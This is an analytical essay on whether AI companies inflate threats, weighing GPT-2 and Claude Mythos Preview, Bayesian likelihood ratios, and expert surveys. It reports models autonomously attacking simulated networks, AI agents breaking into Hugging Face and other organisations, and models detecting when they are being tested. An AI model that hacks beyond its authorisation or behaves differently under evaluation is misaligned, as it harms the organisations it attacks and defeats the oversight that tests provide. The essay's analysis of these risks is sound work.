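Americans have become more worried about AI since 2022. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The NBC poll of March 2026 asked a different question, so its result can't be used to extend Pew's trend.

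The increase came in the months when ChatGPT spread and executives signed the statement on extinction, so Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of the two. Concern then stayed almost level for two years while the warnings continued. The people such warnings could frighten may already have been afraid by 2023, or the warnings may never have mattered much compared with what people saw AI doing.

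This hostility hurt the industry in the November 2026 midterm elections, when voters rejected data centres and many of the politicians whom technology companies favoured. Two days later the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months, as investors expected the new Congress to restrict the industry. Calling the warnings hype did not necessarily reduce the pressure for regulation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September the British politician Darren Jones had said some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype" before share sales, but "either way, governments must now step in".

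Executives' warnings were at most one reason for the vote, but even a small influence could have been costly. The valuation investors expected for Anthropic fell by about $600 billion between the summer and early November. If the warnings caused even a twentieth of that fall, they cost its shareholders $30 billion, more than the company raised from its private sale of shares.

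## Two AI models held back as too dangerous

Most of the gravest warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so nobody can check them against the facts. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each warned about a model they had already trained and withheld it from the public, OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Outsiders have since tested both models, and their results help to show whether a disinterested analyst would have been as worried as the developer. A harmless outcome does not settle this, because a warning can be reasonable given the evidence at the time and still turn out wrong.

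### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It did not estimate how likely these uses were or how much damage they would do.

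The announcement was otherwise fairly modest. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar topics. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a copy. It called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Journalists shortened this to "too dangerous to release", which was stronger than OpenAI's wording. But a company that withholds a model and gives misuse as the reason can expect such headlines. Under Friedman's definition of threat inflation, a speaker can inflate a threat even with cautious wording, if listeners come away more frightened than they should be.

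OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to the larger versions.

Researchers found that GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. In a Cornell study that OpenAI described in August, 72 percent of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers gave the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out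 of 10 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the largest version too.

### Whether anyone misused it

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, looking for attempts to misuse GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports finding some discussion of misuse, but nobody writing the code for it. The people discussing it understood little about the technology and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have briefly increased interest in misusing the model.

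They concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI had, by its own later account, overestimated how soon ordinary troublemakers would use the model. Sam Altman has since said that the fears about GPT-2 were misplaced. By then he was selling far more capable models, which gave him a reason to make early caution look excessive, but his view matches what OpenAI's researchers reported in 2019.

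OpenAI's caution can't fully explain why GPT-2 did so little harm. It might explain the first nine months, although by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and one group later published a similar one. From November anyone could download the full version of GPT-2. If it had made disinformation much cheaper to produce, a wave of machine-written propaganda should have followed, and none did. The delay may have given people time to learn that computers could write convincing text, but it is hard to believe that nine months of preparation was enough to prevent such a wave.

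OpenAI was right about how people would try to misuse language models, but GPT-2 was not good enough to be much use to them. The misuse came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down accounts belonging to five covert influence campaigns, whose operators had used its models to write posts and comments. It said the campaigns did not seem to have gained much of an audience as a result.

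### The rehearsal defence

OpenAI's defenders reply that it was practising for more dangerous models. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued at the time that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. On this view, OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back if it thought some future model would be dangerous, so GPT-2's harmless release does not prove it wrong.

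OpenAI's behaviour partly supports this defence. From the start, it described the decision as an experiment. By November other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer achieve much. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, to give future developers "a test case of a full staged release process". A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington copied the method and released its own text generator, GROVER, in stages. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 more cautiously than the model's apparent power called for, as practice for later systems.

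But this defence also supports part of the critics' case. OpenAI told the public both that it was running an experiment and that it was worried about misuse, and the worry got most of the attention. If OpenAI was deliberately more cautious than GPT-2 required, people who judged the danger by its caution would have been too frightened. GPT-2 was therefore probably a case of mild threat inflation, in which withholding the model frightened people more than OpenAI's carefully hedged claims justified.

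### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic made much stronger claims when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

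Anthropic supported these claims with far more detail than OpenAI had given for GPT-2. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained how Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They also gave Mythos a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. It turned them into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. A less alarming find was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which they did not consider critical and thought an attacker would struggle to use.

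Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few of the flaws because more than 99 percent were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published hashes of the documents they were withholding and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once the document is published, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the document by April, but experts still have to judge whether the flaw is serious.

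### Doubts about the count

To judge a tool like Mythos, people need to know its false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real, because a program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw and still be useless. Anthropic gave no overall rate in April, but it reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

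Anthropic published fuller figures on 22 May. Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202:

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
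| Not a real flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

The false-positive rate was therefore about 9 percent. But the reviewers confirmed Mythos's high or critical rating for only 69 percent of the real flaws, so it had exaggerated the severity of the rest. This measure differs slightly from the 89 percent from April, but it suggests the earlier sample had made Mythos's judgement look better than it was.

Anthropic estimated from these results that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove to be serious, which assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. A critical brief on the security blog flyingpenguin (2026) pointed out that the widely quoted 90.6 percent rate of real flaws applied only to the checked findings, and that Anthropic was relying on the model's assessment of its own work for the rest. Even so, the reviewers had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws in open-source software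 alone. Anthropic's partners reported many more in their own products, so the April claim of "thousands" was probably about right.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data because programmers had repaired so few of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. A reader replied that Schneier could not rule out Mythos's superiority without the data he said was missing.

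Anthropic had already given some reasons for the slow repairs. Programmers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, but most were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs. Many open-source programmers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. These reasons are plausible, but they don't resolve Schneier's objection that outsiders could not examine the findings.

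The developers of cURL could judge Mythos for themselves, because it had examined their program. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that it had found one minor flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that it also raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the AI tools his team already used. Those tools might have left little for Mythos to find, but volunteers then found 18 more flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that one of them had been in the program for 25 years, so Mythos must have missed it.

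### Independent tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one, "The Last Ones", the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The institute published its first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and its results for a newer version of the model in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

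| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version reported in April | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, version reported in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, reported in May | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

No model had completed either range before Mythos. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos had a 45 percent chance of completing "The Last Ones", their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

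The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The test networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. The testers had also told the model to attack. Their results support Anthropic's claim about the model's skill, but they do not show how much damage criminals could do with it.

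Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

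Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 percent more serious flaws than their average for 2025. But Anthropic was giving defenders free credits at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Recognising flaws is easier than finding them in a large program, but AISLE's claim still suggests that Mythos was a smaller advance than its discoveries implied.

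Schneier may therefore have been partly right about finding flaws, but Anthropic had good evidence that Mythos was unusually capable of exploiting them. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Anthropic was also right that other developers would soon catch up, since GPT-5.5 matched the earlier version of Mythos on "The Last Ones" within weeks.

### The public version and later attacks

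On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic did not give the public the ability it had warned about, so the release does not prove that the warning was exaggerated. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, and passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate programs called classifiers check each request for dangerous subjects. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic warned these safeguards were imperfect and might also interfere with harmless requests. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to approved users.

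The public release of Fable 5 is therefore a much weaker test of Anthropic's warning than the release of GPT-2 was of OpenAI's. Anyone could download GPT-2 and use it however they liked, whereas Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls and can block a request or close an account. If criminals do little damage with Fable 5, the safeguards may be working, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. Countries that had repaired their computers for Y2K faced the same ambiguity when little went wrong.

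GPT-5.5 is a slightly better test, as Italy was for Y2K. OpenAI released it to the public, and Epoch noted in June that no cyber catastrophe had followed. This counts against the idea that any model as good as the early version of Mythos would quickly cause a disaster. But OpenAI tries to stop people from using its models for attacks, GPT-5.5 was worse than the final version of Mythos at exploiting flaws, and criminals had had only weeks to learn to use it.

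By the autumn, AI systems had broken into Hugging Face and other real organisations. These attacks began in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own security tests, so withholding a model from the public would not have prevented them. In November, a Fortune headline quoted an expert warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days. The headline does not establish that AI caused these failures, let alone that anyone had used a model like Mythos, but it would be wrong to say Anthropic's warning had come to nothing.

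Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do were therefore mostly justified, though it may have overstated how much better the model was at finding flaws. Its warning of severe consequences was a reasonable inference from those abilities, but nobody has yet been able to test it. In April, most outsiders could not test the claims about ability either. Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times that month that it was hard to judge how far Anthropic was scaremongering without access to the model.

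### Why two cases prove little

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs a network for responsible AI, argues in *Tech Futures* that both announcements follow the same marketing strategy, in which AI companies stir up fear about their own products so that people will trust only them to handle the danger (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026). The evidence does not support the same verdict on both, because OpenAI's researchers soon decided that they had overestimated the immediate threat, whereas independent testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed.

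Two cases are too few to show how often AI developers exaggerate. If one warning in a random sample of two were inflated, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 99 percent. These two were not a random sample, since people remember them because the developers made a public show of withholding the models. The cases were also not independent, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. The change from vague concerns about GPT-2 to detailed evidence about Mythos may partly reflect what they learned from the first attempt.

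Mythos's skill at hacking has some bearing on a forecast of human extinction but does not confirm it. The AI Security Institute showed that the model could take over an undefended network when testers told it to. For AI to kill everyone, a future system would probably have to pursue aims that nobody had given it, keep people from stopping it, and find a way to kill them all. Skill at hacking would make it harder to stop, but the institute's tests did not cover the other steps. The harmless release of GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, is even weaker evidence that a far more capable system would be safe.

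## How much a warning should count from each kind of seller

Someone who hears a company call its product dangerous usually can't inspect the product, but can consider how likely the company would be to say so even if the product were safe. A smoke alarm that sounds in 90 percent of fires and on 1 percent of ordinary evenings is worth responding to. If burnt toast also sets it off, so that it sounds on 45 percent of ordinary evenings, it still detects as many fires, but its owner will learn to ignore it.

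The likelihood ratio of a warning is the probability that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would give it if the danger were not real. The ratio is 90 for the good smoke alarm and 2 for the one that reacts to toast. A warning with a ratio of 1 carries no information, because the speaker was equally likely to give it either way.

### Three sellers and one danger

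The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose listeners think there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and then hear a warning from one of three sellers. The first sells a remedy. The second makes the dangerous product and has something to lose and nothing to gain if people believe the warning. The third also makes the product, but would both gain and lose from alarm.

| Seller | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
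|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of a remedy | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% | 3% |
| Maker who can only lose | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% | 8% |
| Maker with mixed incentives | 70% | 35% | 2 | 18% | 5% |

We can check the result for the maker with mixed incentives by counting its warnings about 1,000 hypothetical dangers of this kind, 100 of them real. The maker warns about 70 of the real dangers and 315 of the other 900, so 70 of its 385 warnings are correct, or about 18 percent. For the same 1,000 dangers, the remedy seller gives 815 warnings, of which 95 are correct, and the maker who can only lose gives 29, of which 20 are correct.

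Silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the remedy seller than from the maker who can only lose by warning. The remedy seller keeps quiet about only 5 of the 100 real dangers, so when a burglar-alarm company has nothing bad to say about a neighbourhood, the neighbourhood is probably safe. The maker keeps quiet about 80 of the 100, so its silence lowers the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 8. If alarm about AI would hurt Nvidia, for example, Jensen Huang's remark that he had never worried about the technology is weak evidence of safety, since he would probably have said it anyway.

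### The number in dispute

Critics and defenders of AI developers disagree mainly about how often a developer would warn even if there were no danger. In the example, the maker with mixed incentives warns in 35 percent of cases where there is no danger. If the figure is 65 percent, its warning raises the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to only 11 percent. If it is 5 percent, the warning raises the estimate to 61 percent.

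Small mistakes about the false-alarm rate matter most for the most credible warnings. If a listener thinks a maker gives false alarms 1 percent of the time but the true rate is 5 percent, the listener will put the chance of danger at 69 percent when it should be 31 percent.

A sincere warning can also be a false alarm. An engineer who already feared AI when he joined a company may warn whatever its tests show, in which case the likelihood ratio of his warning is close to 1, even if he would lose money if people believed him. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and they might well have kept warning even if its models had turned out to be fairly harmless.

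Different statements from the same company can have different likelihood ratios. OpenAI would hardly have announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face if they had not, so that admission has a very high ratio. A prediction that some future system may escape control does the company less harm and can't be checked yet, so the company could easily make it whether or not it was true.

Listeners also start with different estimates of the danger. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand would raise it to only two in a thousand after a warning from the maker with mixed incentives, and to about 20 in a thousand after one from the maker who can only lose by warning. Richard Seymour, who thinks malevolent superintelligence is a fantasy, could therefore agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky about every company's motives and still reach the opposite conclusion about AI.

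### A real danger of the wrong size

The table treats a danger as either real or not, but most disputes about threat inflation, like the one over Y2K, are about size.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, a 90 percent chance of no danger, a 9 percent chance of a moderate one and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic one. A maker almost never warns without reason, so it predicts catastrophe in only 1 percent of the cases where there is no danger. But it uses the same words for moderate and catastrophic dangers, and predicts catastrophe in half of the cases of each kind. After its warning, the chance of some danger rises from 10 percent to about 85 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe rises only from 1 percent to about 8 percent.

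Listeners who believe the maker's warning will correctly conclude that there is a hazard but will probably misjudge how serious it is. To discover this mistake, they would need to know whether the maker uses milder words for milder dangers, not just whether it tells the truth about a hazard existing.

### Which past cases to count

The natural way to replace invented numbers with real ones is to look at how earlier warnings turned out, but the results depend on which warnings are used as the reference class.

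Philosophers have long worried about this problem. A 70-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different survival rates, and an insurer has to choose which group's records to use. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability. Many philosophers had treated it as a defect of only one, frequentism, which defines probability by how often something happens in a group. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to explain which records that belief should follow.

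Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies Hájek's argument to medicine. A doctor who calls her estimate for one patient a personal belief still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistics can reduce this problem for someone making a great many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can find out which groupings predict deaths well, but there is only one AI industry, so groupings for it can't be tested in the same way.

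The third step of the inflation argument, that AI developers' warnings belong with the inflated threats of the past, therefore requires a defence of that choice of class. There are at least three candidate classes.

The broadest class is everyone who profits from alarm. It has the most cases, including the missile gap and Detica's £27 billion estimate, and its record looks bad. But nobody appears to have counted the warnings from this class that proved right, such as security salesmen's warnings about extortion, so these cases can't show how often such warnings are wrong. The class also mixes dangers that were real but overstated, like Y2K, with ones that did not exist, like the stockpiles of banned weapons that American leaders described before invading Iraq.

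Makers speaking about their own products are a narrower class, and most of them denied serious dangers or said nothing. The few that spoke up, such as Reckitt, DuPont and Philip Morris, were right that there was a hazard. Defenders of AI developers would like to use this record, but all three companies had a replacement to sell, and they were describing products that people had used for years rather than predicting what a product they had not yet built would do. DuPont and Philip Morris were also confirming what outside scientists had already shown.

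AI developers fit best with makers whose product's danger is also a sign of its power, but there are hardly any such cases. The clearest are OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders' tests supported Anthropic's much better. Two cases with different results are too few to estimate how often such warnings are right. Arms makers' brochures would add cases, but they are less comparable because customers can test a missile before buying it.

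In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to suspend some experiments that moved genes between organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The American authorities issued strict rules two years later, then relaxed them as the feared accidents failed to happen. The biologists seem to have overestimated the danger of their own technique, but they had no product to sell, so money does not explain the mistake.

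Critics tend to choose the broad class while defenders choose the class of makers, and each choice nearly assumes the conclusion. Hájek suggests that probabilities are always conditional, so it makes no sense to ask how likely a warning is to be inflated without saying what else one takes as given. He concedes that people must still decide which conditional probability to act on.

A feature of a past case affects the likelihood ratio only if it changed how readily the speaker would have given a false alarm. Whether the speaker made the product therefore matters less in itself than whether he would lose by being believed and whether anyone could show that his warning was false. AI developers' predictions of extinction fall between the two classes, because they are hard to refute, like a remedy seller's warnings, but can bring lawsuits and bans, like a maker's admissions. It seems reasonable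 to give them a ratio somewhat above the remedy seller's and well below that of a maker who can only lose by being believed, though the historical record is too thin to set it more precisely.

### Warnings older than the companies

Listeners can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the developers' statements aside and looking to others who give the warning, such as people who gave it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) published a poll of experts that had first appeared in short form in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. They wrote that some people already feared superintelligent AI would arrive within a few decades and pose significant risks to humanity, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines would reach a high level of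 intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write on their If Anyone Builds It website that they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger AI systems.

If this account is right, the founders got the warning from outsiders, so their own warnings partly repeat the earlier ones, and a listener should not give both full weight.

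Several warnings count for much more when the people giving them reached their views independently. Suppose five people each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 32, and a listener who began at 10 percent should end at about 78 percent. If four of them are repeating what they read in the fifth person's book, the combined ratio is only 2, and the listener should end at about 18 percent. Real witnesses fall somewhere between these extremes.

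### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the research behind today's AI systems, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio at 20 percent.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio runs a company that sells AI models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He used to think that machines more intelligent than people were decades away. His warning is more informative than one from someone who has always held the same view, because something must have changed his mind. Bengio now has more of a stake in the question, because he leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and has to persuade donors that the work is needed.

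They have worked together for decades, so they are not independent of each other, and they are not independent of the companies either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists both of them as authors, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Scientists who write papers together have usually discussed the arguments at length, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent scientists.

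But shared training cannot be the whole explanation, because LeCun had much the same training and came to the opposite view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate as less than 0.01 percent, at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's, though the two are equally qualified. LeCun also had a stake in the question. He worked for many years at Meta, which stood to lose from alarm about AI, and he has since founded a start-up to develop a different kind of AI. Discounting everyone with a stake would therefore exclude him as well as Bengio.

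### People who left

Employees who resign give something up, which makes their sincerity easier to judge. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let him keep the shares. He couldn't have counted on that, so his refusal remains good evidence that he meant what he said. He later started a research group that forecasts the development of AI, and that work would attract less attention if people thought AI was harmless.

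Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was real but harder to measure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the reporter. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness, so he could also lose money there if people believe him.

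He is less independent than a stranger to the subject would be. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and later lived among London's "rationalists", who often discuss the risks of AI. At OpenAI he noticed when members of its safety team left, including Kokotajlo. He said he made the decision to resign on his own. He then asked people in AI safety for advice, and they quickly spread his message. Some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. Supporters of faster AI development see a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the largest companies.

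The same article contains evidence against the idea that his circle simply recruited him. Coxon spent three years making models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. A friend tried to persuade him that this work was dangerous, but he carried on. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. What he had read at school did not keep him out of the industry, so something he learned later probably contributed to his leaving. He told Axios that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of the work.

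Judges who follow the *Williamson* ruling would take Coxon's claims one at a time. The Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas printed much of his resignation message in translation, in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He was in a position to know. If this is true, they were understating their fears in public, which is the opposite of deliberate exaggeration.

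Coxon offered little information that outsiders did not already have about whether AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for surrendering his shares but complained that his message was vague and contained no proof. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company's practices. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would.

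Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council in October, as News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports. The repetition should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, because someone who gave up his career over it will testify whether or not he has learned anything new.

Warnings from employees who stayed are hard to weigh because their concern has several possible explanations. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic engineer who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees know more about unreleased models, which would make their concern informative. But they also tend to own more shares, and many of them joined when the company mainly attracted people who already feared AI.

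### Sceptics and surveys

Cal Newport has no formal connection to the AI companies, and he rejects the prediction of extinction on technical grounds. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He doubts that such programs can become superintelligent on their own, because language models are more limited and uneven than the companies suggest in their publicity. He thinks the agents that broke into other organisations belonged to a narrow type that had hacking tools and few restrictions and ran unsupervised for days. But he thinks that type could still do enormous harm.

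Newport also guesses that the companies act from ideology. He believes they could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on expected revenue, and that they continue because their leaders want to bring about a superintelligence that will save or destroy the world. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, and examining the companies' financial interests would not reveal whether the warnings are mistaken.

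Surveys reach researchers whom nobody interviews, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts, an organisation concerned with extinction risk, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the future of the field. One version of a question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that three versions of the question all produced medians of 5 or 10 percent, so the result does not depend on a single wording.

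Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. The organisers had invited about 20,000 people, and roughly six in seven did not answer. If others refused for Dietterich's reason, the people who answered were more worried than the field as a whole. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to nearly the same question before anyone had spoken.

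In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3 percent named existential risks. A further 4 percent named alignment and control, which for some of them may have been the same fear, and about 11 percent named malicious use. Some 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These answers show that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but they don't contradict a median estimate of 5 percent. A person can think there is a 5 percent chance that AI destroys humanity and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

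One small survey suggests that working in the industry does not make people more alarmed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in safety, so the averages are rough. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the theory of AI safety, which he takes as a reason to explain the theory better. But worried people are also more likely to study it in the first place. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

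Forecasters provide the nearest thing to a disinterested estimate. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and at 2 percent by 2100 if progress is slow.

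Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is more than twice the panel's figure for 2050, even though it is for a worse outcome and a shorter period. Anthropic's staff may know things that the panel did not. If they don't, his estimate is inflated by this standard, however sincerely he holds it.

The same forecasters were more worried than the public about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. They had all answered by 10 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
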